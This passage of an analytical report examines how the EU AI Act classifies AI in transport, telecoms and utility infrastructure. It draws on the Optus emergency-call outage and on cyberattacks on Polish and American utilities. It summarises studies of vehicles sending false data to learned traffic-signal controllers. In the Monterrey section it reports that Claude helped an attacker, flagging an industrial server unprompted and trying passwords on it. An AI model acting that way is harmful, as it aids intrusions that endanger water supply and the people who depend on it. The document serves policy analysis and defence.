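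The most surprising item on the Commission's list is real-time translation to help transport staff overcome language barriers between the control centre and drivers, or between drivers and passengers. It doesn't protect infrastructure directly. If the control centre tells a bus driver not to enter a tunnel and the translation omits the "not", people could die, but only because the driver acts on the message. The Commission excludes the power-grid outage warning partly because it only informs a human decision, and a translated message seems no more direct than that.

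The Commission also describes the translation tool as "necessary" for staff, whereas Recital 55 describes safety components as things the infrastructure can run without. The example makes more sense under the dangerous-failure test, but even then only a tool that translates safety instructions should count, not one that translates ticket questions. The Commission should specify which kind of tool it means in the final guidelines, because a supplier of general translation software could hardly guess from the draft that it might be selling a safety component for road traffic.

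By contrast, the European Commission excludes traffic-flow analytics that provide insights without directly triggering changes. This is sensible for a tool that helps engineers plan next year's signal timings. But if a controller imports the tool's recommendations automatically, the analytics become part of the control system, and an error in them can cause the same queue on the slip road. A supplier relying on the exclusion should check how its customers have connected the software.

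### False data from vehicles

Connected controllers depend on messages that the city does not produce. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studies what would happen if a single vehicle sent false data to a signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. The system had performed well at real intersections.

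In their simulations, the false data could make traffic flow 23.4% worse than if the city had never installed the system. In some cases a whole approach jammed, and 22% of vehicles then took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. None of this required conflicting greens, so a conflict monitor would not have intervened.

The study is eight years old and its figures come from particular intersections, so they do not predict the delay in a European city. The system also used a conventional optimisation method instead of a learned model. It was vulnerable because it trusted what vehicles reported, and a learned controller that trusts the same messages can have the same weakness.

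*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) later tested learned controllers directly, by simulating groups of vehicles that sent false information to shorten their own journeys. The vehicles succeeded, but the benefit shrank as more of them joined in. A delivery company might be tempted to do this for its fleet, whereas few people want to jam a junction.

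Digital signatures help to block messages from unregistered devices, but they only prove which device sent a message, so a registered car can still report a false position. Comparing the messages with readings from the city's own detectors is a better safeguard. If vehicles report a queue of ten and the loop in the road registers nothing, the controller should fall back on a fixed plan. Cities that remove their loops to save money on maintenance would lose this check.

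### Why cars, trains and aircraft follow other laws

A car approaching the junction may have its own AI, which keeps it in its lane or brakes for pedestrians. That AI is part of a product, so it follows the product route in Article 6(1). Under this route, it can be high-risk only if the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. The European Commission applies this route even if the supplier delivers the AI separately, for example as a software update.

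The Commission's examples of safety components include AI that monitors a train's speed limit to prevent collisions and derailments. Lane assistance in a car can also qualify, even when the manufacturer sells it as a convenience, because a sudden steering error could cause a crash. ERTICO, a public-private partnership for intelligent transport, welcomes the 2026 amendments for distinguishing driver comfort from safety-critical controls. Lane assistance belongs to both categories, so that distinction won't settle many difficult cases.

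Yet being high-risk has little direct effect here. Section B of Annex I lists the laws on cars, motorcycles, tractors, marine equipment, railways and aviation. Under the amended Article 2(2), as published by the European Union, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk products covered by these laws. This excludes the duties of deployers and Articles 8 to 15, which set requirements on matters such as data, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

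| AI system | Route to high-risk status | Source of the AI requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Signal controller run by a national road authority | Annex III point 2, if it is a safety component | The AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |
| Lane assistance in a car | Article 6(1) | Vehicle law, once the EU adds them |
| Speed supervision on a train | Article 6(1) | Rail law, once the EU adds them |
| Camera that stops a machine when a worker comes close | Article 6(1), if machinery law requires an outside assessment | Machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |

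Articles 102 to 109 connect the AI Act to the sector laws. They generally require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components, but the Commission does not have to copy every requirement. These articles have applied since 27 July 2026, but they set no deadline for those rules.

This affects the dates in companies' plans. ERTICO gives 2 August 2028 as the date high-risk obligations take effect for AI in products, with vehicle safety components as its example. The classification rule does start then, but a car manufacturer's AI requirements will come from vehicle law whenever the EU adopts them, which may be later.

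The separate route makes sense because an authority already has to approve a type of car or train before it goes into service, and a second set of tests under the AI Act could contradict the first. Rail engineers also know far more about braking distances than a general AI regulator would. The drawbacks are delay and uneven treatment. From December 2027 a city's signal controller could have to meet detailed requirements on adversarial inputs, while a car that receives its messages might have none under the AI Act, though general vehicle safety and cybersecurity rules would still apply to the car.

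The 2026 amendments make testing easier in the meantime. The new Article 60a lets Member States allow companies to test high-risk AI in Section B products under real-world conditions. The government must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and each company must agree a test plan with the authority. Public bodies that manage infrastructure must cooperate and remove practical obstacles, including obstacles to physical access. A railway operator could therefore have to arrange track time for a supplier's trial.

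### Machines inside utilities

The most important change for utilities is that machinery moved from Section A to Section B. According to Recital 42, applying machinery law and the AI Act together could lead to overlaps. The Commission must now write requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those developed for the AI Act to show compliance.

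This instruction is much firmer than the one for cars and trains. It sets a deadline and requires the new rules to reflect both the AI Act's requirements for the system itself and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The new rules must also provide a consistent level of protection. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped.

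That is fair for manufacturers, but less so for the companies that use the machines. Article 26, on the duties of deployers, is not among the articles that machinery law has to reflect. Suppose a waterworks has an automatic rake that clears branches from its river intake, and an AI camera stops the rake when a worker comes close. The manufacturer will have AI duties under machinery law. The waterworks will have to keep the machine safe for its staff under workplace law, but it seems it won't have to assign trained people to oversee the AI, as Article 26 would require.

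The product route and Annex III overlap if a supplier sells the example pump unit as a safety part for pumps in general. Read literally, Article 2(2) would then give machinery law precedence, because "only" the listed articles apply to a system that is high-risk under Article 6(1) and related to a Section B product. The direct duties that start in December 2027 would therefore not apply to the general-purpose version, and the machinery requirements might not replace them until eight months later.

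Article 2(2) can also be read as limiting only the duties that come from the product route, so that those under Annex III still apply. This seems the better reading, because Recital 42 gives the special nature of machinery as the reason for the change and does not mention loosening the rules for drinking water. But the Act has no sentence on overlaps between Section B and Annex III, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

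The overlap may also be smaller than it looks. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. If that phrase covers only models that keep learning after installation, a pump unit with a fixed model might need no such assessment on this ground. It would then not be high-risk under Article 6(1), and only Annex III would make it high-risk. Until the Commission clarifies this, a utility can protect itself by requiring the supplier to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements in the purchase contract.

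### What the aviation and rail regulators have done

Aviation has made the most visible progress. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its AI guidance, a concept paper, in March 2024. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places formal rulemaking in a consolidation phase from 2024 to 2027.

In November 2025 EASA opened its first consultation on AI rules. The agency says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds directly to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The proposal covers the areas of aviation named in Article 108 and could later extend to others. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency also wanted to leave room for controlled experiments where the risk is lower. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build this general framework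 into the rules for each area. A paper it prepared for a September 2026 conference in Kuala Lumpur also covers a proposed third issue of the guidance (EASA, 2026).

The 2026 amendments require the Commission to take the AI requirements into account under seven more articles of the aviation regulation, in fields such as air operations and aerodromes. Recital 44 describes this as a technical correction, and the existing approval authorities remain in charge.

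In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway overrun alerts as a possible first application of certified AI in aviation, followed by the detection of other air traffic. An overrun alert warns the crew that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. This is a cautious first application because the pilots still decide whether to land, although they may have only seconds to respond.

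The EU Agency for Railways appears to have published no comparable draft AI specifications. Rail companies must already assess the risks of significant technical changes, so a supplier could not install a learned speed monitor without a risk assessment. But the supplier and its assessor would have to work out for themselves how much evidence a learned model needs.

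## Telecoms and data centres: fire alarms, network control and emergency calls

Trains, connected traffic signals and remote pumping stations all rely on telecoms networks, which Annex III point 2 covers as "critical digital infrastructure". The Commission's only example of a high-risk AI system in this sector protects a building from fire. But a network can also endanger people by failing to connect a call to an ambulance service, even when its buildings and cables are undamaged.

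### What critical digital infrastructure covers

The list is in point 8 of the annex to the CER Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It names the providers of nine kinds of service:

- internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other
- the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses (except root name servers)
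- registries for top-level domains such as .fr
- cloud computing
- data centre services
- content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages and videos close to users
- trust services, such as electronic signatures
- public communications networks
- publicly available communications services, such as telephony

Point 8 covers communications networks only if they are public, so it excludes private fibre that a grid operator owns and uses to control its substations. AI that manages that fibre would have to qualify under electricity supply instead.

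Under recital 20 of the critical entities directive, most of the directive's duties do not apply to digital companies, because the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already covers them. Governments should still identify the important ones as critical entities, since every other sector depends on them. On the Commission's reading of the AI Act, that identification determines whether a mobile operator's AI can be high-risk. Being identified may therefore matter more to the operator under the AI Act than under the critical entities directive.

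### The fire alarm in a cloud centre

The Commission's high-risk example is an AI system that controls the fire alarm in a cloud computing centre. The draft doesn't describe the technology, but a typical system might draw air from the server hall through pipes and count the smoke particles in it, while other sensors measure heat and the gases that failing batteries give off. A model could distinguish builders' dust from the smoke of an overheating cable. It could then alert staff, stop the fans, cut the power to a row of servers or release a gas that smothers the fire.

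Many halls use nitrogen or argon, which put out most fires by lowering the share of oxygen in the air from 20.9% to about 12.5%. If the displaced air escapes through vents as the gas mixes in, the volume of gas needed is

G = V × ln(20.9 / 12.5) ≈ 0.51 × V

where V is the volume of the hall. A hall of 1,000 cubic metres needs about 510 cubic metres of gas.

If the AI misses a fire, the flames can trap staff and destroy the servers, and customers may lose data. Releasing the extinguishing gas by mistake is less serious but still expensive. Staff have to leave quickly, the noise of the release can damage hard disks, and the servers may overheat once the fans stop. The hall also has no gas left for a real fire until somebody refills the cylinders.

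These costs can conflict with safety. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a hall has a fire once in 200 years, a missed fire costs €100 million and a false discharge costs €500,000.

| Alarm setting | Fires missed | False discharges | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 10% | One in 50 years | €60,000 |
| More sensitive | 1% | One in 2 years | €255,000 |

An operator who considered only cost would choose the less sensitive setting and miss ten times as many fires. Engineers can avoid much of this conflict by having the AI alert staff at the faintest sign of fire but releasing the gas only when a conventional detector also triggers. This delays the gas until the second detector reacts. Lithium batteries are harder to protect, because gas can put out the flames without cooling the cells, which may then reignite.

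Recital 55 mentions the alarm by name, and the European Commission adds that no exemption in Article 6(3) applies. It reaches this conclusion without considering backups, although data centres commonly have manual alarms, sprinklers or both. If a backup were enough to take a protective system out of the high-risk class, the alarm in the Commission's example would often not be high-risk.

### AI that changes network settings

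The European Commission's draft excludes AI that improves the service quality and operation of digital infrastructure. Its examples are managing fault tickets, optimising the network for customers' needs, answering questions about a maintenance manual and predicting network load. The draft also excludes AI that acts as a "mere conduit", passing on traffic without controlling its content or destination.

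These exclusions make sense for planning tools. A wrong load forecast may lead an operator to buy too little equipment, but engineers have months to notice. However, "optimising the network" can also mean letting software change settings on live equipment, which is increasingly common and has much more immediate effects.

In a mobile network, network-control software reads measurements from the masts, predicts demand, chooses new settings, applies them and checks whether the service has improved. It may tilt an antenna, adjust the signal strength at which a phone moves to the next mast, or send traffic by another route. It may also switch off some of a mast's transmitters at night to save electricity. Engineers may approve every change, or set limits and let the software act within them.

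An automated controller that has learned a bad rule can apply it to thousands of masts before anyone complains, whereas an engineer who mistypes a value at one mast affects only one neighbourhood. Operators reduce this risk by trying a change at a few sites first and reversing it if the measurements get worse. This works only if they measure emergency calls specifically, because these are such a tiny share of all calls that a setting can block them and still improve the average.

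### The Optus outage

Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, had an emergency call failure on 18 September 2025. For about 14 hours, most of its customers' calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, failed in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales.

EU law did not apply, and there is no sign that AI played any part. Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for Optus's board, found at least ten mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia. The trade newsletter CommsDay described the mistakes in detail in articles republished by the Australian telecoms association TelSoc. It attributes them to people and does not mention AI.

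The work was a routine firewall upgrade. In six earlier upgrades of the same kind, nobody had isolated the equipment. This time an Optus engineer decided to isolate it as a precaution, which is safe only if someone diverts the traffic first. Optus's instructions did not clearly include that step. Nokia then chose a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include the diversion, and nobody caught the error in three peer reviews.

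| Time on 18 September | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | Nokia locks a gateway without diverting its traffic |
| Minutes later | An alert appears, and Nokia attributes it to the planned work |
| About half an hour later | After a second alert, Optus opens an incident but does not investigate |
| 10:13–14:11 | Five customers report that they cannot reach Triple Zero, and staff escalate none of the reports |
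| 13:31 | The South Australian ambulance service contacts Optus, which then tests emergency calls |
| 13:51 | Optus declares a major incident |
| 14:20 | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |

Ordinary calls soon moved to other gateways, but emergency calls did not. Each emergency call needed a fresh registration, and the phone had to determine whether to try another gateway, another company's network or another radio technology. Only 150 of 605 emergency call attempts connected, 84 by another route within Optus and 66 through its competitors Telstra and TPG.

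Schott's review also examined a timer that limits how long a phone keeps trying before it looks for an alternative. Other Australian operators set it to between 150 and 600 seconds. Optus had shortened it to 10 seconds because the regulator was concerned that some Google phones could not reconnect after a failed emergency call. During the outage, the short limit appears to have made phones less likely to find another network. Some iPhones began searching for 3G, which Australian operators had already shut down. Optus has since restored the 600-second limit.

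Optus shortened the timer to solve a real safety problem, and on an ordinary day the change may well have helped. An AI system trained to tune a network would be prone to the same mistake, because its data would contain millions of ordinary calls and almost no days on which a gateway was locked.

Optus's monitoring failed because it tracked emergency calls through a single national figure, which hid failures in individual states. If a region makes 5% of a country's emergency calls and three-quarters of them fail, the national failure rate rises by less than four percentage points. An AI detector that received only the national figure would have the same limitation.

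Optus linked two deaths to the outage, and coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. DITRDCSA, the Australian department responsible for communications, had earlier put the number at three. The department also said Optus first told it that up to ten calls might have failed, and that it learned the full extent only the following afternoon.

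The Australian communications regulator, ACMA, took Optus Mobile to court in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches of two obligations to connect and carry emergency calls (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, so the total could in theory reach about A$251 million if the court upholds every allegation.

### Would an AI that caused this be high-risk?

If a European operator that is a critical entity buys AI to do some of the work that went wrong at Optus, the AI's classification depends heavily on whether the test is physical protection of the infrastructure, as in the Commission's draft, or danger to health from failure, as in Article 6(1b).

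| AI system | Protects the infrastructure physically? | Could its failure endanger health? |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that isolates gateways and diverts their traffic | No | Yes, if emergency calls stop connecting |
| Optimiser that sets the emergency-call timer | No | Yes, if phones then fail to switch networks |
| Ticket tool that closes alerts it considers part of planned work | No | Possibly, if nobody else sees the alerts |
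| Load forecast for next year's equipment purchases | No | Hardly |

None of these systems is high-risk under the Commission's test. The Optus gateway was undamaged throughout the outage, and an engineer could unlock it to restore service. Even an AI designed only to detect and reroute failed emergency calls would be unlikely to qualify, because it would protect callers rather than equipment. The draft has the same gap for AI that prevents chlorine overdoses in drinking water, although Article 3(14) and Recital 55 both cover the protection of people.

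The Commission counts blocking a protective response as endangerment, which counts against the objection that a telecoms failure only keeps help from a caller who is already in danger, such as someone having a heart attack. The Commission's case for covering connected traffic controllers includes blocked ambulances, so it would be hard to justify covering an AI that delays an ambulance in traffic while excluding one that prevents anyone from calling it.

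Looking at what each system controls answers a more serious objection, that this reasoning could make nearly all network software high-risk because someone may need help during any outage. A tool that can change the route, registration or timing of emergency calls can cause harm directly and predictably, unlike a load forecast. The ticket tool falls between them, and its status should depend on whether it can hide an alarm from staff. The Commission's blanket exclusion for managing fault tickets is too broad, given that people at Optus and Nokia twice failed to act on an alert that pointed to the real fault.

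Phones can switch to another network when one fails, but at Optus this worked for only 66 of the 605 attempts (11%). That weakens any argument from a supplier that this fallback stops its own system's failure from endangering people. According to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*, Schott suggested that standards and regulations may not have kept up with changes in networks and phones. A backup should count in the classification only if somebody has tested it with the phones people use.

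The Australian Senate committee that investigated the Optus outage recommended mandatory roaming, which would let customers use another company's network when their own is unavailable. This would help when masts lose power or an entire network fails. It might have helped less in the Optus outage, because ordinary calls still worked and phones were unlikely to detect that the network had failed.

Under the text of the amended Act, the controller and the timer optimiser should be high-risk. A supplier could still argue that Annex III requires a protective purpose, and the Commission's draft would support that argument. The final guidelines should include an emergency-call example, because failed emergency calls are probably the most direct way a telecoms network can cause deaths.

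### When other sectors lose the network

An outage can also endanger people who are not making a call. Many pumping stations and remotely controlled switches on local power grids send their data over public mobile networks. If the link fails, the controller on site normally keeps running its program, and protective devices with their own sensors still work. But control room staff can no longer monitor or operate the equipment, so the company has to send people to the site.

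In some water systems, a mobile network failure can disrupt pump control as well as supervision. A hilltop tank may be several kilometres from the pump that fills it and send its level readings over the mobile network. If the readings stop, a program designed to prevent overflow stops the pump. If the tank holds 600 cubic metres and the town uses 50 an hour, the tank is empty after 12 hours. The pressure then collapses, and dirty groundwater can enter the pipes. A program that keeps the pump running on a timer avoids this, but the tank may overflow.

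An outage can realistically last about twelve hours. On 8 July 2026, a software defect in the systems that keep time across its network caused an outage at Telstra, another Australian operator. Telecompaper's *Telstra blames software defect for nationwide mobile outage* reports that Telstra identified the problem at about 4:30 am and that it was fixed by 4 pm. *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a press release from a political party, the Nationals, summarises Telstra's evidence to the Senate. It reports that about 45% of calls and data were affected at the peak, and that 604 emergency calls encountered an error.

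The best-documented effect on other infrastructure was on railways. V/Line, which runs regional passenger trains in Victoria, Australia, still could not operate them the next morning (Holmes, 2026, *'Today is possible'*), well after Telstra had repaired its network. A utility should likewise plan for disruption that outlasts the outage, since staff may have to visit its stations, restart equipment and check readings before they resume normal control.

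Lawmakers recognised this kind of dependence in Recital 5 of the CER Directive, which warns that a disruption in one company or sector can have "cascading effects" elsewhere. That does not mean a telecoms supplier's AI should be high-risk whenever a pump somewhere relies on the network. The supplier usually cannot know which of millions of SIM cards is used to control a pump, whereas every operator knows that it carries emergency calls. The water company is better placed to manage the danger to its pump, by adding a second link on another route, keeping a larger reserve in the tank and running a local program that works without the network.

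The same applies to the example pump unit if one of its flow sensors is remote and reports over a mobile network. The unit should detect that the reading is missing, alert the control room when it can, and leave protection of the main to the pressure switch and the relief valve, neither of which needs a mobile signal. The water company can test this by disconnecting the link on a quiet day, with a technician at the pump.

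## Two attacks on utilities: Poland in 2025 and Monterrey in 2026

The mobile link that carries a remote flow reading to the example pump unit can fail, and an intruder can also get in through it. In December 2025, attackers used such a link to enter the control network of a Polish heating plant and stop its turbine. The following month, an attacker inside the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, used commercial AI models for much of the work. Investigators have published detailed accounts of both attacks.

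### Thirty wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. A month later, CERT Polska, one of Poland's three national incident response teams, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. SecurityWeek reported that CERT Polska's head, Marcin Dudek, knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country.

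A wind farm connects to the grid through a substation, which is usually unstaffed. A remote terminal unit there sends measurements to the company that runs the local grid and carries out that company's commands. At each farm the attackers came in through a device that served as both a firewall and a gateway for remote maintenance. Anyone on the internet could reach its login page, and a password was enough to get in. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts across sites, so one stolen password may have opened several farms. Known security flaws had also left some of the gateways vulnerable for long periods. CERT Polska could not recover complete logs because the attackers reset the gateways when they left.

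Much of the equipment behind the gateways still had its factory passwords. The attackers disabled remote terminal units, communications equipment and some of the computers that display a substation's status. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating because turbines and solar panels can run without remote commands. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but concludes that the Polish grid would have stayed stable that day even if all 30 sites had stopped.

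Ordinary precautions protected some equipment and might have protected more. Where a display computer had its own administrator password, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer survived. The relays would have switched off the vulnerable account automatically if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. Some of the remote terminal units could check whether new software carried a valid digital signature, but nobody had turned the check on, and a flaw in the feature might have let the attackers bypass it anyway.

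At the large heat and power plant, the attackers had been stealing information for months before they tried to erase the company's computers. Security software detected their program altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. A second attempt the same day also failed.

CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group known as Static Tundra. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* links the group to Russia's FSB security service and reports that other firms suspect Sandworm, another Russia-linked group.

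### The heating plant and the private mobile network

A smaller heat and power plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, was attacked the same morning. Its steam turbine and process-water treatment system stopped. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the operator assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake, and it reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. It took more than three months to work out what had happened, and published its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* in August 2026.

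The attackers had reached the heating plant through a wind farm. Grid companies often connect to remote equipment through a private mobile network, which uses a phone company's masts but is separate from the public internet. The wind farm's router and a controller with a built-in modem at the heating plant were both on one such network, and its settings allowed any device to connect to any other. The attackers used the router to find the controller, which still had its factory password, and used that controller to enter the plant's control network.

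To guard against this kind of intrusion, the grid company required wind farms to exchange data with it only over a serial connection, a simple link that is hard to use for anything else. But it had no rules for the router's administration page, which anyone inside the farm's network could open. The installer had changed the router's factory password, and CERT Polska could not establish how the attackers got past the new one.

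The attackers explored the plant's network for a week. On 29 December they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password of their own. At about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The resets erased the controllers' logs, which is one reason the investigation took so long.

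According to CERT Polska, this is the first known attack to use a private mobile network to get into a control network. The same settings were common among the operators it surveyed in Poland, and it believes they are widespread elsewhere. It recommends preventing devices on such a network from connecting to each other, and trusting a private network outside the company's control no more than the internet.

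### An AI model finds the industrial gateway

The attacker in Monterrey began in the water utility's office network. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the same campaign compromised nine Mexican government bodies according to Check Point Research, or 11 according to Dragos, an American industrial cybersecurity company. Gambit Security, another security company, found the evidence and asked Dragos to analyse the attack on the utility.

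Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker divided the work between two families of language models. Anthropic's Claude planned much of the intrusion and wrote the tools for it, including a 17,000-line program. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and turned it into reports in Spanish. Across the whole campaign, Check Point Research (2026) counts 1,088 instructions from the attacker, which led the AI to carry out 5,317 commands, or about five per instruction.

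While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that passed data between the office systems and the industrial equipment. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker had not asked it to look for industrial systems. Claude nevertheless recognised the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target and recommended trying to log in. A single password protected the server's control page. Claude collected likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed. The attacker then went back to stealing data, and Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached the utility's control systems.

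Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* concludes more broadly that utilities may have to worry about more attackers if an AI model can point out industrial equipment to people who would previously have overlooked it. Many more attackers know how to break into office networks than know anything about industrial equipment.

This concern is reasonable, but recognising an industrial server is only one of the skills an attacker needs. To burst the example main, an intruder would have to understand how its valves and pumps affect the pressure, and nothing in Dragos's account suggests that Claude did. Crude disruption is much easier, because someone who can log in to a controller can stop a pump without understanding hydraulics. Help from AI is therefore likely to matter soonest in attacks of this kind.

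### How far the evidence goes

Dragos concludes from the Monterrey case that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities need to detect intruders inside their industrial networks. It sells a platform for monitoring such networks and advertises it on the download page for its full report. Monterrey is poor evidence for the conclusion, because the attackers did not get past the password. The smaller Polish heating plant is better evidence, because the attackers spent a week in its control network and the plant still blamed the contractors.

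Other parts of the account deserve more trust. Dragos examined more than 350 items from the attacker's own servers, mostly scripts that the AI had written. It also plays down the danger, although it sells protection and could gain from exaggerating it. Dragos says that the AI used well-known methods and that Dragos has seen no attacker whose AI could disrupt infrastructure on its own.

There is strong evidence of what the AI did but much weaker evidence of how much difference it made. Dragos estimates that the AI reduced days or weeks of programming to hours, but nobody ran the same intrusion without AI for comparison. The attacker showed no knowledge of industrial systems but may have had some. The attack also used models available in January 2026, and later models are more capable.

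Researchers mostly learn about careless attackers. The Monterrey attackers left their records where Gambit could recover them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the attackers in a campaign that continued into June 2026 had left the interface they used to consult AI models open to the internet. Those attackers targeted a transport organisation, Mexican ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, and apparently used AI to repair scripts that kept failing. Unit 42 describes data theft rather than interference with pumps. It discusses the campaign alongside Gambit's findings, so the two may not be independent cases.

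### American water systems in 2026

Attacks on American utilities did more physical harm in 2026, apparently without help from AI. On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a warning, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Within a few days, utilities in at least seven states had reported that intruders had changed the passwords and network addresses of their controllers. Some utilities lost water pressure, and there was flooding. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 100 water systems targeted in July (Abdullahi, 2026, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*).

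In one Minnesota city, the affected controllers tracked water levels, pressure, pumps and alarms over a mobile network, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told the newspaper that the attackers were picking small utilities whose controllers were reachable from the internet and still had default passwords, which he called "very low-hanging fruit". In the town of Braham, staff noticed a fault in the well that feeds the water tower. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that they isolated the affected system, loaded a backup and restarted the plant within 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the tower usually holds enough for two days.

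An earlier series of attacks is more relevant to safety components. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI and six other US government bodies describe how attackers altered the programs in controllers and the values on operators' screens. The changes disabled important shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter a dangerous state without warning. At one site, the altered program still did its normal job but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

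Attackers can use the same methods in Europe. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research that Unit 42 published on 30 November about an Iran-linked group. The group's targets included the British energy sector as well as American water utilities, and again the controllers were reachable from the internet.

### The cases compared

| | Poland, December 2025 | Monterrey, January 2026 | US utilities, 2026 |
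|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Remote-access gateways, then a private mobile network | The office network | Controllers reachable from the internet |
| Industrial expertise | Considerable: the attackers could damage several makes of equipment | None visible; the AI recognised the industrial server | Little to change a password, much more to rewrite safety logic |
| Role of AI | Probably wrote part of one data-erasing program | Planned much of the intrusion and wrote its tools | None reported |
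| Physical effect | One turbine and one water treatment system stopped briefly | None | Loss of pressure and flooding at some utilities |

AI played only a small part in the attack in Poland. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote the part of a program that overwrote files at the manufacturing company, because the code contained nonsensical comments. Its method of overwriting was meant to save time but was slower than overwriting the whole file.

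Passwords explain the outcomes better than the use of AI does. A factory password let the attackers into the Polish heating plant, and a password that Claude could not guess kept the Monterrey attacker out of the utility's industrial server. The attack that used AI most had the least physical effect, but three cases are too few to infer much from that, especially since the Monterrey attacker was mainly after data.

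None of the investigators mentions an AI safety component among the targets. The Polish reports list the damaged equipment by make and function, so they would probably have included one if it had been damaged. There is less evidence from Monterrey, but the only industrial target Dragos names is the data server and its control page. In the closest case, the American one, attackers disabled shutdown and alarm functions in ordinary controllers. There are probably still few AI components for attackers to find, so their absence from these reports does not mean that they would resist attack.

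### What an intruder could do to the pump unit

An intruder who has reached the example pump unit's network would not need any knowledge of machine learning to disable the unit. If it still has its factory password, the intruder can log in and switch it off. Someone with administrator access could also raise the alarm threshold so high that the unit never acts, or install damaged software, as the attackers did to remote terminal units in Poland.

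Deceiving the model takes more work because the altered readings have to be consistent with each other, as the experiments with anomaly detectors showed. An intruder with enough access to do this will often have an easier option.

Deceiving the unit with altered readings would still be worth the effort in some situations. A well-designed unit raises an alarm when someone switches it off, whereas a deceived unit appears to be working normally. The attackers who falsified operators' screens in the United States evidently wanted to stay unnoticed. An intruder might also control only the mobile link from the remote flow sensor and be unable to log in to the unit, so altering the readings would be the only available attack. The AI Act is therefore right to require protection against adversarial inputs, but a water company with a limited budget should deal with passwords and exposed devices first.

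AI also tends to bring new connections. A conventional pressure switch needs none. The supplier of the pump unit may want a login for maintenance, a route for delivering new versions of the model, and a mobile link to an extra flow sensor. If each connection independently has a chance p of letting an intruder in during a year, the chance that at least one of n connections does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

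If p is 2%, an invented figure, a station with only its supervisory link has a 2% risk, and the three new connections raise it to 7.8%. The supplier can avoid part of this increase by having a technician install new versions on site and by sending the unit's readings out for analysis through a device that physically cannot pass anything back.

The assumption of independence is optimistic if the supplier uses one maintenance password everywhere. Suppose it has installed the unit at 50 waterworks, and attackers have a 2% chance of obtaining any given password in a year. With separate passwords, an average of one waterworks is exposed each year, and the chance of more than five being exposed in a year is below 0.1%. With a shared password, the average is still one, but there is a 2% chance each year that all 50 are exposed at once. That is much closer to the large-scale harm that led lawmakers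 to put infrastructure on the high-risk list. The FBI and EPA saw signs of this problem in July, as several victims had similar networks set up by outside companies.

Moving the links to a private mobile network helps only if somebody configures it properly. The FBI and EPA suggested such networks as one way to protect modems, nine days before CERT Polska described how attackers had used one in Poland. A private network hides a controller from the public internet, which might have been enough to stop many of the American attacks. But the water company should also ask the network's operator whether other customers' devices can connect to the pump unit, and have someone test the answer.

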